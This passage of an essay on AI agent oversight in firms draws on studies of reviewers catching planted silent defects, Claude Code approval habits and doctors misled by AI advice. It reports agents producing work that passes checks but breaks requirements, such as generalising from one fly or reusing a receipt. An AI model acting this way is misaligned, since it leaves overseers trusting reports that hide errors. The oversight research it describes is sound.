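Ouchi describes a case where it holds. A parts distributor's purchasing department had only 22 employees, who bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. The warehouse that stored and shipped the items needed about 1,400 employees. The buyers did not have to know how anyone made the parts. They asked three or four manufacturers for a price and compared the answers, and the company could check a sample of what arrived. But the buyers also considered what they knew about each supplier's honesty and past performance. Some parts were so unusual that only one or two companies could make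 them, and those contracts needed closer evaluation.

Checking work can take much less time than doing it and still require expertise. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models, used tasks from 44 occupations that took an experienced professional seven hours on average. Graders compared finished work without being told who or what had produced it, and each comparison took over an hour on average. But the graders came from the relevant occupation, and they still agreed with one another only 71 per cent of the time. They also had at least two versions to compare, whereas a reviewer in a firm usually has one. The test did not include graders from outside the occupation, so it does not show how much worse they would have done.

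Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer a model of when a firm can afford to check. In their notation, the cost of verifying a task is:

c = w × t / S

- w is the expert's wage.
- t is the time until the true result becomes known.
- S is the checker's relevant experience.

A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, but an investor in a new company may wait years to discover a mistake. Even if the checking itself is quick, the firm is exposed to an error until someone finds it. Experience reduces this exposure because an expert can often foresee how something will turn out.

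The formula implies that knowledge matters most where results are slow to appear. If a novice and an expert both earn a wage of 1, and the expert has five times the novice's experience, checking a result that appears after one day costs 1 with the novice and 0.2 with the expert. If the result takes 100 days, the costs are 100 and 20. A firm willing to spend 30 could use either person for the quick task but only the expert for the slow one. The expert loses this advantage if their wage is more than five times the novice's. Catalini and colleagues warn that when work is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, firms may deploy agents without affordable oversight. The formula is theoretical, and they do not estimate it from data.

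The objection is therefore strongest when a firm can measure results cheaply and soon, before any damage spreads, and weaker when results are slow or the available measure misses what matters. Ouchi warns that a control system built on poor measurements tends to reward a narrow range of bad behaviour. Choosing a good measure may itself take expertise, which would fit Tiwana and Keil's finding that outside knowledge strengthens outcome control.

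Judging some results also requires knowing how they were produced. Passi and Singh define a method as an agreed way of doing a task so that others can trust, reproduce or contest the result. The fruit-fly laboratory's agent produced an acceptable average speed by measuring only one fly, and checking the number alone would not have revealed this. Similarly, a set of accounts has to follow accounting rules even if the final profit figure is right.

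Managers who supervise specialists often rely on other people's knowledge. A hospital administrator can't assess an operation, but the surgeon spent years being trained and certified by people who can. Ouchi uses hospitals to illustrate this, noting that doctors are certified for their integrity as well as their skill. The administrator's supervision works partly because the profession has already done much of the checking, so its success is weak evidence that a deployer without relevant expertise can supervise an agent.

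The wholesaler could reasonably rely on results for many of its payments. A stock count in May, compared with what it had paid for, would reveal the 200 missing valves, and a regular supplier would probably take £8,000 off the next bill. It has no such check for the web shop's code, where the first sign of a security flaw might be a customer calling about stolen card details.

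## What reviewers' knowledge does to error detection

Unlike the studies of software clients, several newer experiments count the errors reviewers catch, though they test individuals rather than firms. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) planted errors in an AI agent's code and recorded which programmers found them.

### Silent defects in the laboratory

Each of the 36 participants used a coding agent to write six short functions in Python. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it failed automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect: it passed the checks but broke a written requirement or failed in an unusual case. The code had to pass the checks before participants could submit it, and the researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could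 read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a £50 charge and a £50 refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal it.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. Beginners fixed 16.7 per cent, intermediate programmers 39.1 per cent and advanced programmers 57.1 per cent. These groups were small, with 6, 23 and 7 people, and participants had rated their own proficiency. Beginners fixed two defects out of twelve, so one more would have raised their rate to 25 per cent. The correlation between proficiency and success was moderate, at 0.34, and only just statistically significant. That more proficient programmers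 fixed more defects is therefore more believable than the exact percentages. Even the advanced programmers failed to fix six defects out of fourteen.

Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants who often delegated multistep tasks to AI were no more thorough or effective than the rest, though an experiment with 36 people could easily have missed a small benefit.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that their work met every requirement. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they had failed to fix a silent defect, and the less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident. A firm therefore can't identify its weak reviewers by asking how sure they are. Asking how thoroughly they checked may be slightly more useful. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost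 a point more thorough on the one they fixed. But the ratings did not show which people were more thorough than others.

Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They must have spent some of the extra time on repairs, so another five minutes of checking would not necessarily have exposed the defects they missed. They also typed for a smaller share of the time when they caught the defect, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A manager who judged reviewers by their visible activity might therefore pick the wrong ones.

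### Where the checking failed

Dissanayake and colleagues recorded how far participants got with each silent defect. The experiment had two rounds of three tasks each, and participants saw the results of their first three solutions before starting the second round.

| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 defects) | Round 2 (35 defects) |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
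| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect | 10 | 18 |

The last row includes one defect in each round that a participant fixed by another route.

Almost all participants did some extra checking, but in 23 cases it was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work without saying what to look for. In five other cases, they tested for a plausible problem that was not the real one. In another five, their test exposed the defect but they did not realise what the output meant.

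The comparison between absorptive capacity and oversight began with recognising a wrong action. In this experiment, most failures came before that step, because the reviewer had not thought of the right thing to test. Prior knowledge could plausibly help with that. One participant noticed that the supplied example did not test whether the code ignored capital letters, tried it, and found that the code failed. Another understood the expected output but not all of the code, and accepted the code once the tests passed. The stage counts combine all the participants, so they don't show at which stage the advanced programmers did better.

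The refund defect also shows that domain knowledge can come from outside programming. An accounts clerk who knows no Python could think of testing a charge against an equal refund.

Participants did not check more often in the second round, but they recognised 54 per cent of the silent defects, up from 31 per cent. Seeing their earlier results may have taught them that this agent's code could pass the checks and still be wrong, although they also had more practice by then. The effect of seeing a failure may be brief. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group included only six people, so this is weak evidence at most.

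### What 400,000 coding sessions add

The laboratory tasks were short, and nobody depended on the results. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers ordinary use in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

Anthropic had its model, Claude, read each transcript and rate the user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. Claude looked at how precisely people gave directions, what they asked it to verify, and whether they corrected it more than it corrected them. The rating applies to the task, not the person's career. A senior engineer asking a first question about Rust, a programming language, counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can tell Claude which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and spot the month-end case it gets wrong.

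Anthropic also used Claude to assess whether people had done what they set out to do. It called a session a verified success if there was also hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the request or the user's confirmation. Novices reached verified success in 15 per cent of sessions, and people rated intermediate or higher did so in 28 to 33 per cent. Novices reached at least partial success in 77 per cent of sessions, compared with 91 to 92 per cent for the more experienced groups. These comparisons adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject, the month, and whether the user had a software job.

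Expertise also mattered when a session hit trouble, such as an error or a failed test. Experts reached verified success in 15 per cent of these sessions, compared with 4 per cent for novices. Novices abandoned 19 per cent of them without writing any code, while everyone else abandoned between 5 and 7 per cent. Experts and novices were probably stuck on different problems, because the average estimated value of a troubled session roughly doubled from the lowest expertise level to the highest.

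Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, and Anthropic concludes that a working grasp of the subject provides most of the benefit, while deep specialisation adds only a little. This is plausible if the user's main job is to say clearly what they want and notice when they have not got it, while the agent supplies the technical detail. But Anthropic did not test that explanation, and the ratings may account for some of the pattern. Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, so a bad session may have made the user look more like a novice.

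Anthropic measured whether sessions succeeded, not whether users detected errors. In the laboratory experiment, when a user missed a silent defect, the code still passed its checks and the user was usually happy with it. Anthropic's method could have counted such a session as a verified success. If experts are especially good at finding what the tests miss, Anthropic's figures would understate their advantage. Advanced programmers in the laboratory were much better than intermediate ones at fixing silent defects, though the groups were small.

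Occupation mattered less than expertise. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 per cent of the time and everyone else 29 per cent. Each of the ten largest occupational groups was within seven percentage points of the software group. This seems to contradict Dissanayake and colleagues, who found that programming proficiency helped. Both findings could hold if detecting different errors requires different knowledge. An accountant can tell whether a script applies the right rules, but may not realise that it leaves customers' data exposed. Anthropic's measure could count the wholesaler's web shop as a success once it took an order, even if it had that flaw.

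Experts also had more to review at a time. A typical prompt from an expert set off 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for a novice. Experts may have used some of the advantage of knowing the work to delegate more of it.

### What practice with an agent changes

People supervise an agent differently as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to more than 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns they interrupted rose from about 5 per cent to 9 per cent, where a turn is the work the agent does between one prompt and its next stop.

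Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a change of strategy. New users approve every step and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users might interrupt more because they have better instincts about when to look. If so, auto-approval lets a knowledgeable person concentrate on the steps that need attention.

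These figures could also reflect growing complacency. Users who have turned off the approval step can object only by interrupting, so they could interrupt more even if they paid less attention overall. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with mistakes. In Anthropic's sample, 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17 per cent came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. The most experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. Anthropic included only people who had joined since late September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day.

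Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contains better evidence of complacency. The company had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and swapped one approval request in each session for an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and Anthropic was promoting an automatic check that replaces these requests. Still, such a steep fall within a session suggests that repetition wears down attention.

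But Claude Code's users do not approve everything so readily. They accept 97 per cent of requests to act, yet reject 39 per cent of Claude's plans. A plan contains choices that a knowledgeable person can disagree with, whereas most individual commands are probably harmless. Users may also be supervising plans well but commands badly. Neither set of usage figures shows which interpretation is right, because neither includes how many wrong actions users approved.

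Interviews with developers suggest that experienced users may not watch their agents closely. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 developers who used agents at work, 12 of them colleagues at Microsoft. The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched the agent run, and mostly skimmed when they did. This may be because they gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and developers may have changed their habits as agents took on longer work.

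Even these experienced users relied on shortcuts to review the results. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of its work, took passing tests as proof of correct code, and looked over the output for anything odd. When they lacked the knowledge to judge the agent's work, they trusted it. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything an agent produces, but trusting the tests lets silent defects through.

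### Doctors given wrong advice

Medicine provides the clearest experiments outside programming, because researchers can decide when the AI is wrong and compare people at different stages of training. The doctors in these experiments judge advice rather than supervise an agent that acts, so the results apply mainly to recognising errors.

Orson Xu and colleagues asked nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, to diagnose skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that the explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21 per cent when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady despite the bad advice. Medical students, who had much less practice, deferred to wrong advice more than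 physicians did.

Two smaller experiments compared radiologists. In the first, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. In the second, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 trainee radiologists read written reports on 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, and chose the next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

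| Experiment | Reviewers | Accuracy with correct advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Early-stage trainees | 77.3% | 45.3% |
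| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Advanced trainees | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The radiologists' experience made a large difference only when the advice was wrong. When it was correct, the three groups were within three percentage points of each other, so a hospital that saw only those cases would have had almost no reason to prefer the experienced radiologists. The wholesaler's two clerks likewise look identical in a month without errors.

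Even the very experienced radiologists lost 37 points, while the advanced trainees in the other experiment lost hardly any. This may be because Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions correct so that the radiologists would trust the system. The trainees' task may also have been easier, because somebody had already put the findings into words and the false risk estimates were typically about 40 points off. Each group of trainees had only ten people, so the difference could also be partly due to chance.

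Specialists are particularly vulnerable to wrong advice that seems to have evidence behind it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone and then again after seeing an AI system's answer and its sources. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. In 48 cases, though, the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. Physicians gave up their correct answer in 2 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the AI, and in 15 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

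Xu's team found that doctors were more likely to defer if they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view. These dermatologists had already written down an answer, and many still abandoned it. The wholesaler's experienced clerk could make a similar mistake with the April invoice. If she saw the right supplier, order number and quantity on the receipt, she might feel reassured unless she also checked the date.

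When errors are rare, expert reviewers can also object to more correct outputs than wrong ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. A clerk who did equally well on 1,000 payments, 30 of them wrong, would catch about 13 errors and hold up 97 correct payments. Her manager might well ask her to object less often.

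Research on AI in law has so far paid little attention to how reviewers' knowledge affects error detection. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reviews studies of how often legal AI tools make mistakes, how well AI checks citations and whether law professors prefer its answers. None of these studies compares reviewers with different amounts of legal knowledge. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) includes a survey of 380 law students in India. Students who had already come across invented citations reported checking more often, but the paper leaves to future research whether professional experience protects lawyers from trusting AI too much.

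### Knowing the work and knowing the tool

The evidence that domain knowledge helps reviewers catch errors is stronger than the evidence for AI-relevant knowledge. Programmers who knew Python well fixed more silent defects, and doctors with more training resisted more bad advice. AI-relevant knowledge is harder to assess because researchers have mostly measured how much people use AI, which may be a poor measure of how well they understand its failures. Users learn from an agent's mistakes only if they find out about them, so an experienced user who has accepted many silent defects may have learned mainly that agents are reliable.

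Doctors with formal training in AI were also misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. All could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, and about 70 per cent did, according to the medical publication NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 14 percentage points lower than the other after adjustment. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

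Knowledge of the tool may be more useful before the agent starts. The developers in the Microsoft interviews set limits for the agent based on failures they had seen or could imagine, and one kept a list of things it must never delete. Their sense of what an agent usually gets wrong also helped them decide how much detail to put in a plan. These are the developers' own accounts, and nobody measured whether the limits prevented errors. But the accounts suggest that steering an agent draws on AI-relevant knowledge more than auditing its output does. Some limits, such as the rule against using a receipt twice that the wholesaler lacked, also require domain knowledge.

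Experience with AI agents is a poor substitute for knowledge of the work being reviewed. One interviewed developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, had shipped a feature in it. The developer had read every line and thought the code looked legitimate, but admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Despite being an experienced user of agents and reviewing the code carefully, the developer could still have missed any defect that only a Go programmer would notice.

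### From one reviewer to a firm

These experiments controlled the agent's errors or the AI's advice, but none randomly assigned participants' knowledge. Advanced programmers might also be more patient or enjoy looking for faults, which could help them catch errors. Knott similarly argued that underlying ability might explain both research spending and its returns. If the same is true of reviewers, a firm should not expect its beginners to catch 57 per cent of silent defects after a Python course. Anthropic adjusted for the type of work and the user's occupation, but this does not remove the problem.

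Laboratory error rates are also much higher than most firms would tolerate. A third of the coding tasks had a silent defect, and 12 of the last 40 suggestions to the radiologists were wrong. One programmer began to suspect "a trap in the questions" after the first round and checked more carefully. A clerk who has seen months of correct payments has less reason to be suspicious, so detection at work could be worse. But another programmer made little effort because the tasks felt unimportant, and would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

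A firm can also use more than one reviewer, though none of these studies tested this. Extra reviewers help less if they miss the same things. In the coding experiment, participants fixed the refund defect 75 per cent of the time, but the defect in the Conflicts task only 8 per cent of the time. If two reviewers each had these chances and worked independently, at least one would fix the refund defect 94 per cent of the time, but the Conflicts defect only 15 per cent of the time. To catch errors like the one in Conflicts, the firm would do better to choose a second reviewer who knows something the first does not.

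## Where the knowledge has to sit inside a firm

A firm can choose a second reviewer whose knowledge adds to the first's only if someone there knows what each of them knows. Cohen and Levinthal treat this awareness as part of absorptive capacity, which in their view depends on the links between employees as well as on the employees themselves. If the people who understand the work never compare what they know with the people who understand the agent, a deployer can employ both and still have only nominal oversight.

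### Gatekeepers and their colleagues

When outside experts' knowledge is very different from that of most of a firm's staff, a few employees tend to become gatekeepers who follow outside developments and translate them for the rest. If the outside knowledge is close to the staff's daily work, the staff can follow it unaided, and a gatekeeper mainly saves them time.

A gatekeeper can't do the learning for everyone else, because colleagues need some background to understand what the gatekeeper tells them. Suppose the wholesaler's IT manager reads that agents sometimes substitute a similar record for a missing one, and sends a warning to the accounts department. A clerk who knows roughly how the agent searches may think of suppliers that deliver in instalments, while one who doesn't will probably file the warning with the other IT notices.

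Colleagues need some shared language, but Cohen and Levinthal warn that they can share too much. People with the same specialism understand one another well but may struggle to learn from anyone outside it. This might explain why project groups in a 1982 study by Katz and Allen communicated less with outsiders the longer they had been together. Ideally, colleagues' knowledge overlaps enough for them to talk to one another but differs enough for each to notice things the others would miss.

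Creating that overlap takes time. Cohen and Levinthal mention Japanese companies that moved research staff into marketing or manufacturing, often for several years. They also expect trouble when one department simply hands a design to the next, and cite a study in which closely linking the stages of product development made it faster. An engineer who configures an agent and passes it to the accounts department with a user guide makes the same kind of handover. But these examples are about developing products, and nobody in them was checking for another person's mistakes.

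### The limits of a central AI team

Gatekeepers are less useful when technology changes quickly and unpredictably, because nobody can be sure which part of the firm needs a given piece of news. A single gatekeeper may send it to the wrong people or to no one. Cohen and Levinthal recommend exposing a fairly broad range of employees to outside information instead.

Many companies would give oversight of agents to a central AI governance team, which approves tools and sets rules for every department. Such a team is a gatekeeper in a fast-moving field. Suppose a developer updates its agent so that it stops less often when a record is missing and looks for a substitute instead. The change hardly matters for an agent that chooses adverts, but it makes the payment agent more likely to accept the March receipt for the April valves. The central team reads about the change in the release notes, but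 to foresee this effect it would have to know how the valve supplier delivers, and it can't know such details about every department.

A central team also depends on clerks to report what they see. A clerk who sees the agent choose an odd receipt may correct it and carry on, without realising that the agent could make the same mistake when it orders stock. The central team is well placed to spot that pattern, but only if it hears about the receipt. The warning about gatekeepers is therefore a reason not to rely on a central team alone. A firm with only two people who understand agents may have good reason to put them together, and they can still set limits that apply across the firm, such as a ban on changing bank details.

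### Pedota and cognitive duality

Research on absorptive capacity has mostly assumed that people do all of a firm's learning. In *Minds and machines* (*Research Policy*, 2026), Pedota argues that this no longer holds, because AI systems also produce knowledge by finding statistical patterns in data. He first mapped earlier papers on AI and how firms handle knowledge, looking for gaps and contradictions. He then conducted 40 interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with managers and technical staff at eight Italian companies that treat AI as a core asset, each with fewer than 250 employees. The companies both used and sold AI, so the interviewees could describe their clients' projects as well as their own.

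Pedota adds four components to absorptive capacity:

- Data heritage is the data a firm has accumulated, which affects what its AI systems can learn next, even in unrelated fields.
- Data absorption effort is the time and money a firm spends on acquiring and managing data for AI, as distinct from its search for knowledge.
- Virtualisation of tacit knowledge means storing in an AI model the skills that experts find hard to put into words, so that colleagues can use them.
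- Cognitive duality is the ability to combine domain knowledge with AI-relevant knowledge, so that people and AI systems make up for each other's weaknesses.

Cognitive duality, the combination of domain knowledge and AI-relevant knowledge, is the component closest to oversight. Domain experts know what a system is for and how well it should perform, so they can quickly recognise an anomaly in its output. People with AI-relevant knowledge can then reconfigure the system and judge which changes are feasible. One person may have both kinds of knowledge, but Pedota found that they are more often split between colleagues who work closely together. Even within one department, the two groups have to talk regularly, because the AI experts need to hear about changes in the work and the domain experts need to understand the system's logic well enough to tell when it no longer suits the work.

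One interviewee, the head of innovation at a data management company, said that people who know their field perfectly "often can't even explain what they need". Another, a chief technology officer, warned that firms should be most careful once they begin to trust an algorithm, because a change in the firm's processes may cause the algorithm to act in unintended ways. For example, an agent might match invoices correctly for a year, then make errors when a supplier that used to send whole orders starts shipping in instalments.

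The interviews are good evidence of how practitioners think errors come to light, but Pedota did not measure whether firms with more cognitive duality catch more errors, and he had no comparison group of firms that lacked it. Many of the systems his interviewees described were models that a firm can retrain on its own data, but firms usually can't do this with an agent they buy.

He also wants his concept to help domain experts trust AI predictions enough to question their own assumptions. This could help a firm that is stuck in old habits, but it may conflict with oversight, so a firm that is good at learning from AI may not be as good at catching the AI's mistakes. The dermatologists who abandoned correct answers after seeing an AI system's sources were also questioning their own assumptions.

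### How an error passes between two experts

Suppose the wholesaler had hired an engineer to work with its accountant on setting up the payment agent. The accountant tells the engineer that the agent should pay an invoice only if there is a receipt for the same quantity on the same order. She doesn't add that a receipt can support only one payment, because no bookkeeper would need to be told.

The engineer knows that the agent may use a similar record when it can't find the right one. He therefore tests it on invoices with no receipt and on invoices for the wrong quantity, and the agent rejects both. He doesn't test two deliveries on one order because he doesn't know that any supplier ships in instalments. The accountant checks fifty of the agent's payments, finds them all correct and signs off.

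When the agent reuses the March receipt in April, the engineer's logs show that it followed the rule. The accountant sees the word "matched" and assumes that the agent found a new receipt. Both did competent work, and a short conversation could have prevented the mistake. If the accountant had mentioned instalments, the engineer would probably have tested them. If he had told her what the agent does when a record is missing, she might have asked whether it could reuse an old receipt.

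If the accountant and the engineer each approve every payment separately, they will still miss errors that take both kinds of knowledge to recognise. Suppose that of 100 errors, the accountant can recognise 40, the engineer can recognise another 30, and the remaining 30 require both kinds of knowledge. Separate reviews would catch at most 70, however carefully each person worked. To catch the rest, the reviewers have to share what they know, or one of them has to learn some of the other's job.

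In the computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, biologists and computer scientists evaluate agents together. In one task, an agent must label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance" (on the ground) or "swing" (in the air). The agent calculates the leg's speed, smooths the figures and can then label everything above a cutoff as swing. These labels make sense only while the fly is walking, because flies also move their legs to groom themselves, so the agent must match the speeds to a second file that marks the walking periods.

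Checking the agents' work required knowledge of both programming and biology. A programmer who knew nothing about flies could confirm that the code ran properly and never ask about grooming, while a plausible plot could keep a biologist who had never programmed from noticing the one-frame shift that comes from mixing programming languages. To object to the agent that used one fly to represent the whole group, the team had to follow its steps and know the laboratory's method.

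Passi and Singh do not report which specialist noticed which problem, and Ryo, the lead researcher, explained both the walking pattern and the one-frame shift to them. The laboratory is therefore stronger evidence that finding some errors requires two kinds of knowledge than that it requires two people.

### Three ways to staff oversight

A deployer could assign oversight to a central team of AI specialists, to reviewers embedded in each department, or to mixed teams of domain and AI specialists. The table compares what each would probably catch and miss. None of these studies tested the designs against one another, so the comparison is based on the arguments above.

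| Design | Would probably catch | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Central team of AI specialists | Excessive permissions; failures that recur across departments | Breaches of local rules, such as using a receipt twice |
| Domain experts embedded in departments | Actions that look wrong to someone who knows the work | Failures that look normal to anyone who doesn't know how agents fail; patterns across departments |
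| Mixed teams | Errors that require both kinds of knowledge | Errors in work the team has no time to review; anything its members all take for granted |

The wholesaler's experienced clerk is an embedded reviewer, and she caught the April error without help from an AI specialist. She had seen the agent pick a convenient record before, so she had a little of the engineer's knowledge. If she left, the wholesaler would lose both her experience as a clerk and what she had learned about the agent.

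A firm could also embed an AI specialist in the accounts department. But if Katz and Allen's finding applies to reviewers, that specialist may gradually hear less from outside and fall behind in learning how newer agents fail. Regular contact with AI specialists elsewhere, or a move to another department every few years, might prevent this. Mixed teams could become insular for the same reason.

Mixed teams also take time from people who are in short supply. They are probably most useful when a firm sets up an agent, changes its rules or investigates a mistake. Embedded reviewers can handle the daily approvals, and a central group can track changes to the agent. At a small wholesaler, the mixed team might be one clerk and the IT manager reviewing unusual payments for an hour a week.

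Under any of these designs, a puzzled clerk has to know whom to ask. Cohen and Levinthal count knowing "who can help with what problem" as part of a firm's critical knowledge. Passi and Singh advise deployers to decide in advance who may halt an agent, order it to repeat a task or withdraw its access to other systems. They also recommend a set route for teams to pass concerns upwards. Without such a route, the clerk may find the right expert and still be unable to stop the payment.

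### Whether directors need to understand AI

Company directors influence how much work the firm gives to AI agents and how much it spends on supervising them. They also have to judge what managers tell them. A director who hears that staff review every large payment should know enough to ask how many wrong payments the staff approve. That takes some of the same knowledge the specialists have, though probably much less than a reviewer needs.

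Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 66 per cent of directors said their boards had little or no knowledge or experience of AI, and nearly a third said AI was not on their agendas. According to PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026), the share of S&P 500 companies that disclose AI as a risk rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 83 per cent in 2025. The share of S&P 500 directors with disclosed AI expertise rose from 1.5 per cent in 2021 to 2.7 per cent in 2025.

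A board that adds an AI expert does not necessarily use the expertise. Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood examined the boards of 1,120 large and medium-sized companies in developed countries for *Enhancing AI Governance*, a 2026 report from the research institute of the index provider MSCI. Between December 2021 and June 2025, the share of boards with at least one AI expert rose from 15 to 25 per cent. But only 14 per cent had an expert whom the report counted as integrated. To qualify, the expert had to be independent, have a financial stake in the company's success, sit on fewer than four boards, and hold a leadership role or a seat on an important committee. Experts who fell short most often lacked such a role or seat.

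Tufford and colleagues conclude that most boards with AI expertise have not integrated it, but their own figures suggest that slightly more than half have. Their criteria are also debatable. Investors who discussed the results noted that European companies less often pay directors in shares, so European boards that oversee AI well may score poorly on the test of financial stake. They added that a director can sit on a committee without influencing it. The study did not examine whether integrated experts improved oversight of AI.

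Some evidence suggests that a board needs several knowledgeable directors. *Digitally Savvy Boards* (Woerner, 2025) describes two studies that searched the biographies of directors at large American companies for technology keywords. In the 2019 study, companies with three or more "digitally savvy" directors performed better financially than others, but companies with one or two did not. One board chair recalled that two such directors "talked mostly to each other", but that with a third, technology became part of every conversation. This fits the argument about shared language, although one chair's memory is weak evidence that three is the threshold.

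The researchers repeated the analysis in 2024. With the original keywords, 72 per cent of boards counted as savvy and the link with performance had disappeared. It returned when they switched to keywords for newer technologies, including AI. On this measure, 26 per cent of companies had savvy boards, and their average return on equity was 10.9 percentage points above their industry's average, while the others were 3.8 points below. Woerner takes this as a sign that boards must keep up with technology. But successful companies may also find it easier to recruit directors with fashionable experience, and a high return on equity does not mean that a company catches its agents' errors.

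Lawyers have questioned whether most boards need a designated AI expert. Gesser, Juergens and Regner (2026), in *Board Oversight of AI*, accept that boards must find a way to supervise technical matters that put the company at risk. Morrison (2026), in *Director AI Expertise Considerations & Alternatives*, summarises their firm's reservations about appointing a specialist: few people have both deep AI expertise and a director's qualifications, AI is central to relatively few businesses, and other directors may defer too much to the expert. A board that defers in this way has the same weakness as a firm with a single gatekeeper.

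Several of the investors who discussed the MSCI study thought a minimum of AI knowledge for every director might matter more than having one expert on the board. They also suggested judging a board's oversight by how heavily the company relies on AI. By that standard, the wholesaler's directors should understand how the payment agent matches receipts before they let it pay more than £10,000 without human approval, but they could leave the choice of online adverts to someone else.

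## What enterprise software projects show about buyers who could not judge the system

Boards and senior managers were approving systems they did not understand long before AI agents existed. An enterprise system is software that runs a basic function, such as payroll or purchasing, across a whole organisation. The buyer typically chooses a commercial package, pays outside specialists to adapt it, and must then decide whether it is ready to use. Researchers have applied absorptive capacity to these projects, and official inquiries into one of the worst failures recorded who knew what before the launch.

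### What the surveys measured

In *Technology Diffusion and Organizational Learning*, Attewell (1992) argued that some firms were late to adopt business computing because firms put off bringing a complex technology in-house until they have enough know-how to install and run it. The usual explanation for late adoption is that firms with few connections to existing users hear about a technology late.

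If so, a firm that ran its own computers had probably learned something about them first, but a firm that uses AI agents may not have. The plumbing wholesaler could subscribe to an agent and write its instructions in an afternoon, so a lack of know-how would hardly delay adoption, though it might still prevent the firm from supervising the agent. Attewell also left open which organisations adopt a technology while the knowledge barriers are still high, a question that *The Assimilation of Software Process Innovations* addressed.

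Saraf, Liang and colleagues (2013), in *How does organisational absorptive capacity matter in the assimilation of enterprise information systems?*, surveyed users of enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, which combine functions such as accounts, stock and payroll. They studied assimilation, meaning how far the system had become part of the organisation's work after adoption. Potential capacity (understanding outside knowledge) and realised capacity (using it) both had a positive effect on assimilation.

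Organisations with more potential capacity responded more strongly to pressure to imitate others, while those with more realised capacity responded more strongly to normative pressure, which comes from shared expectations about good practice. A knowledgeable firm may therefore follow its competitors further into a new technology than an ignorant one would, which does not obviously help it notice the technology's mistakes.

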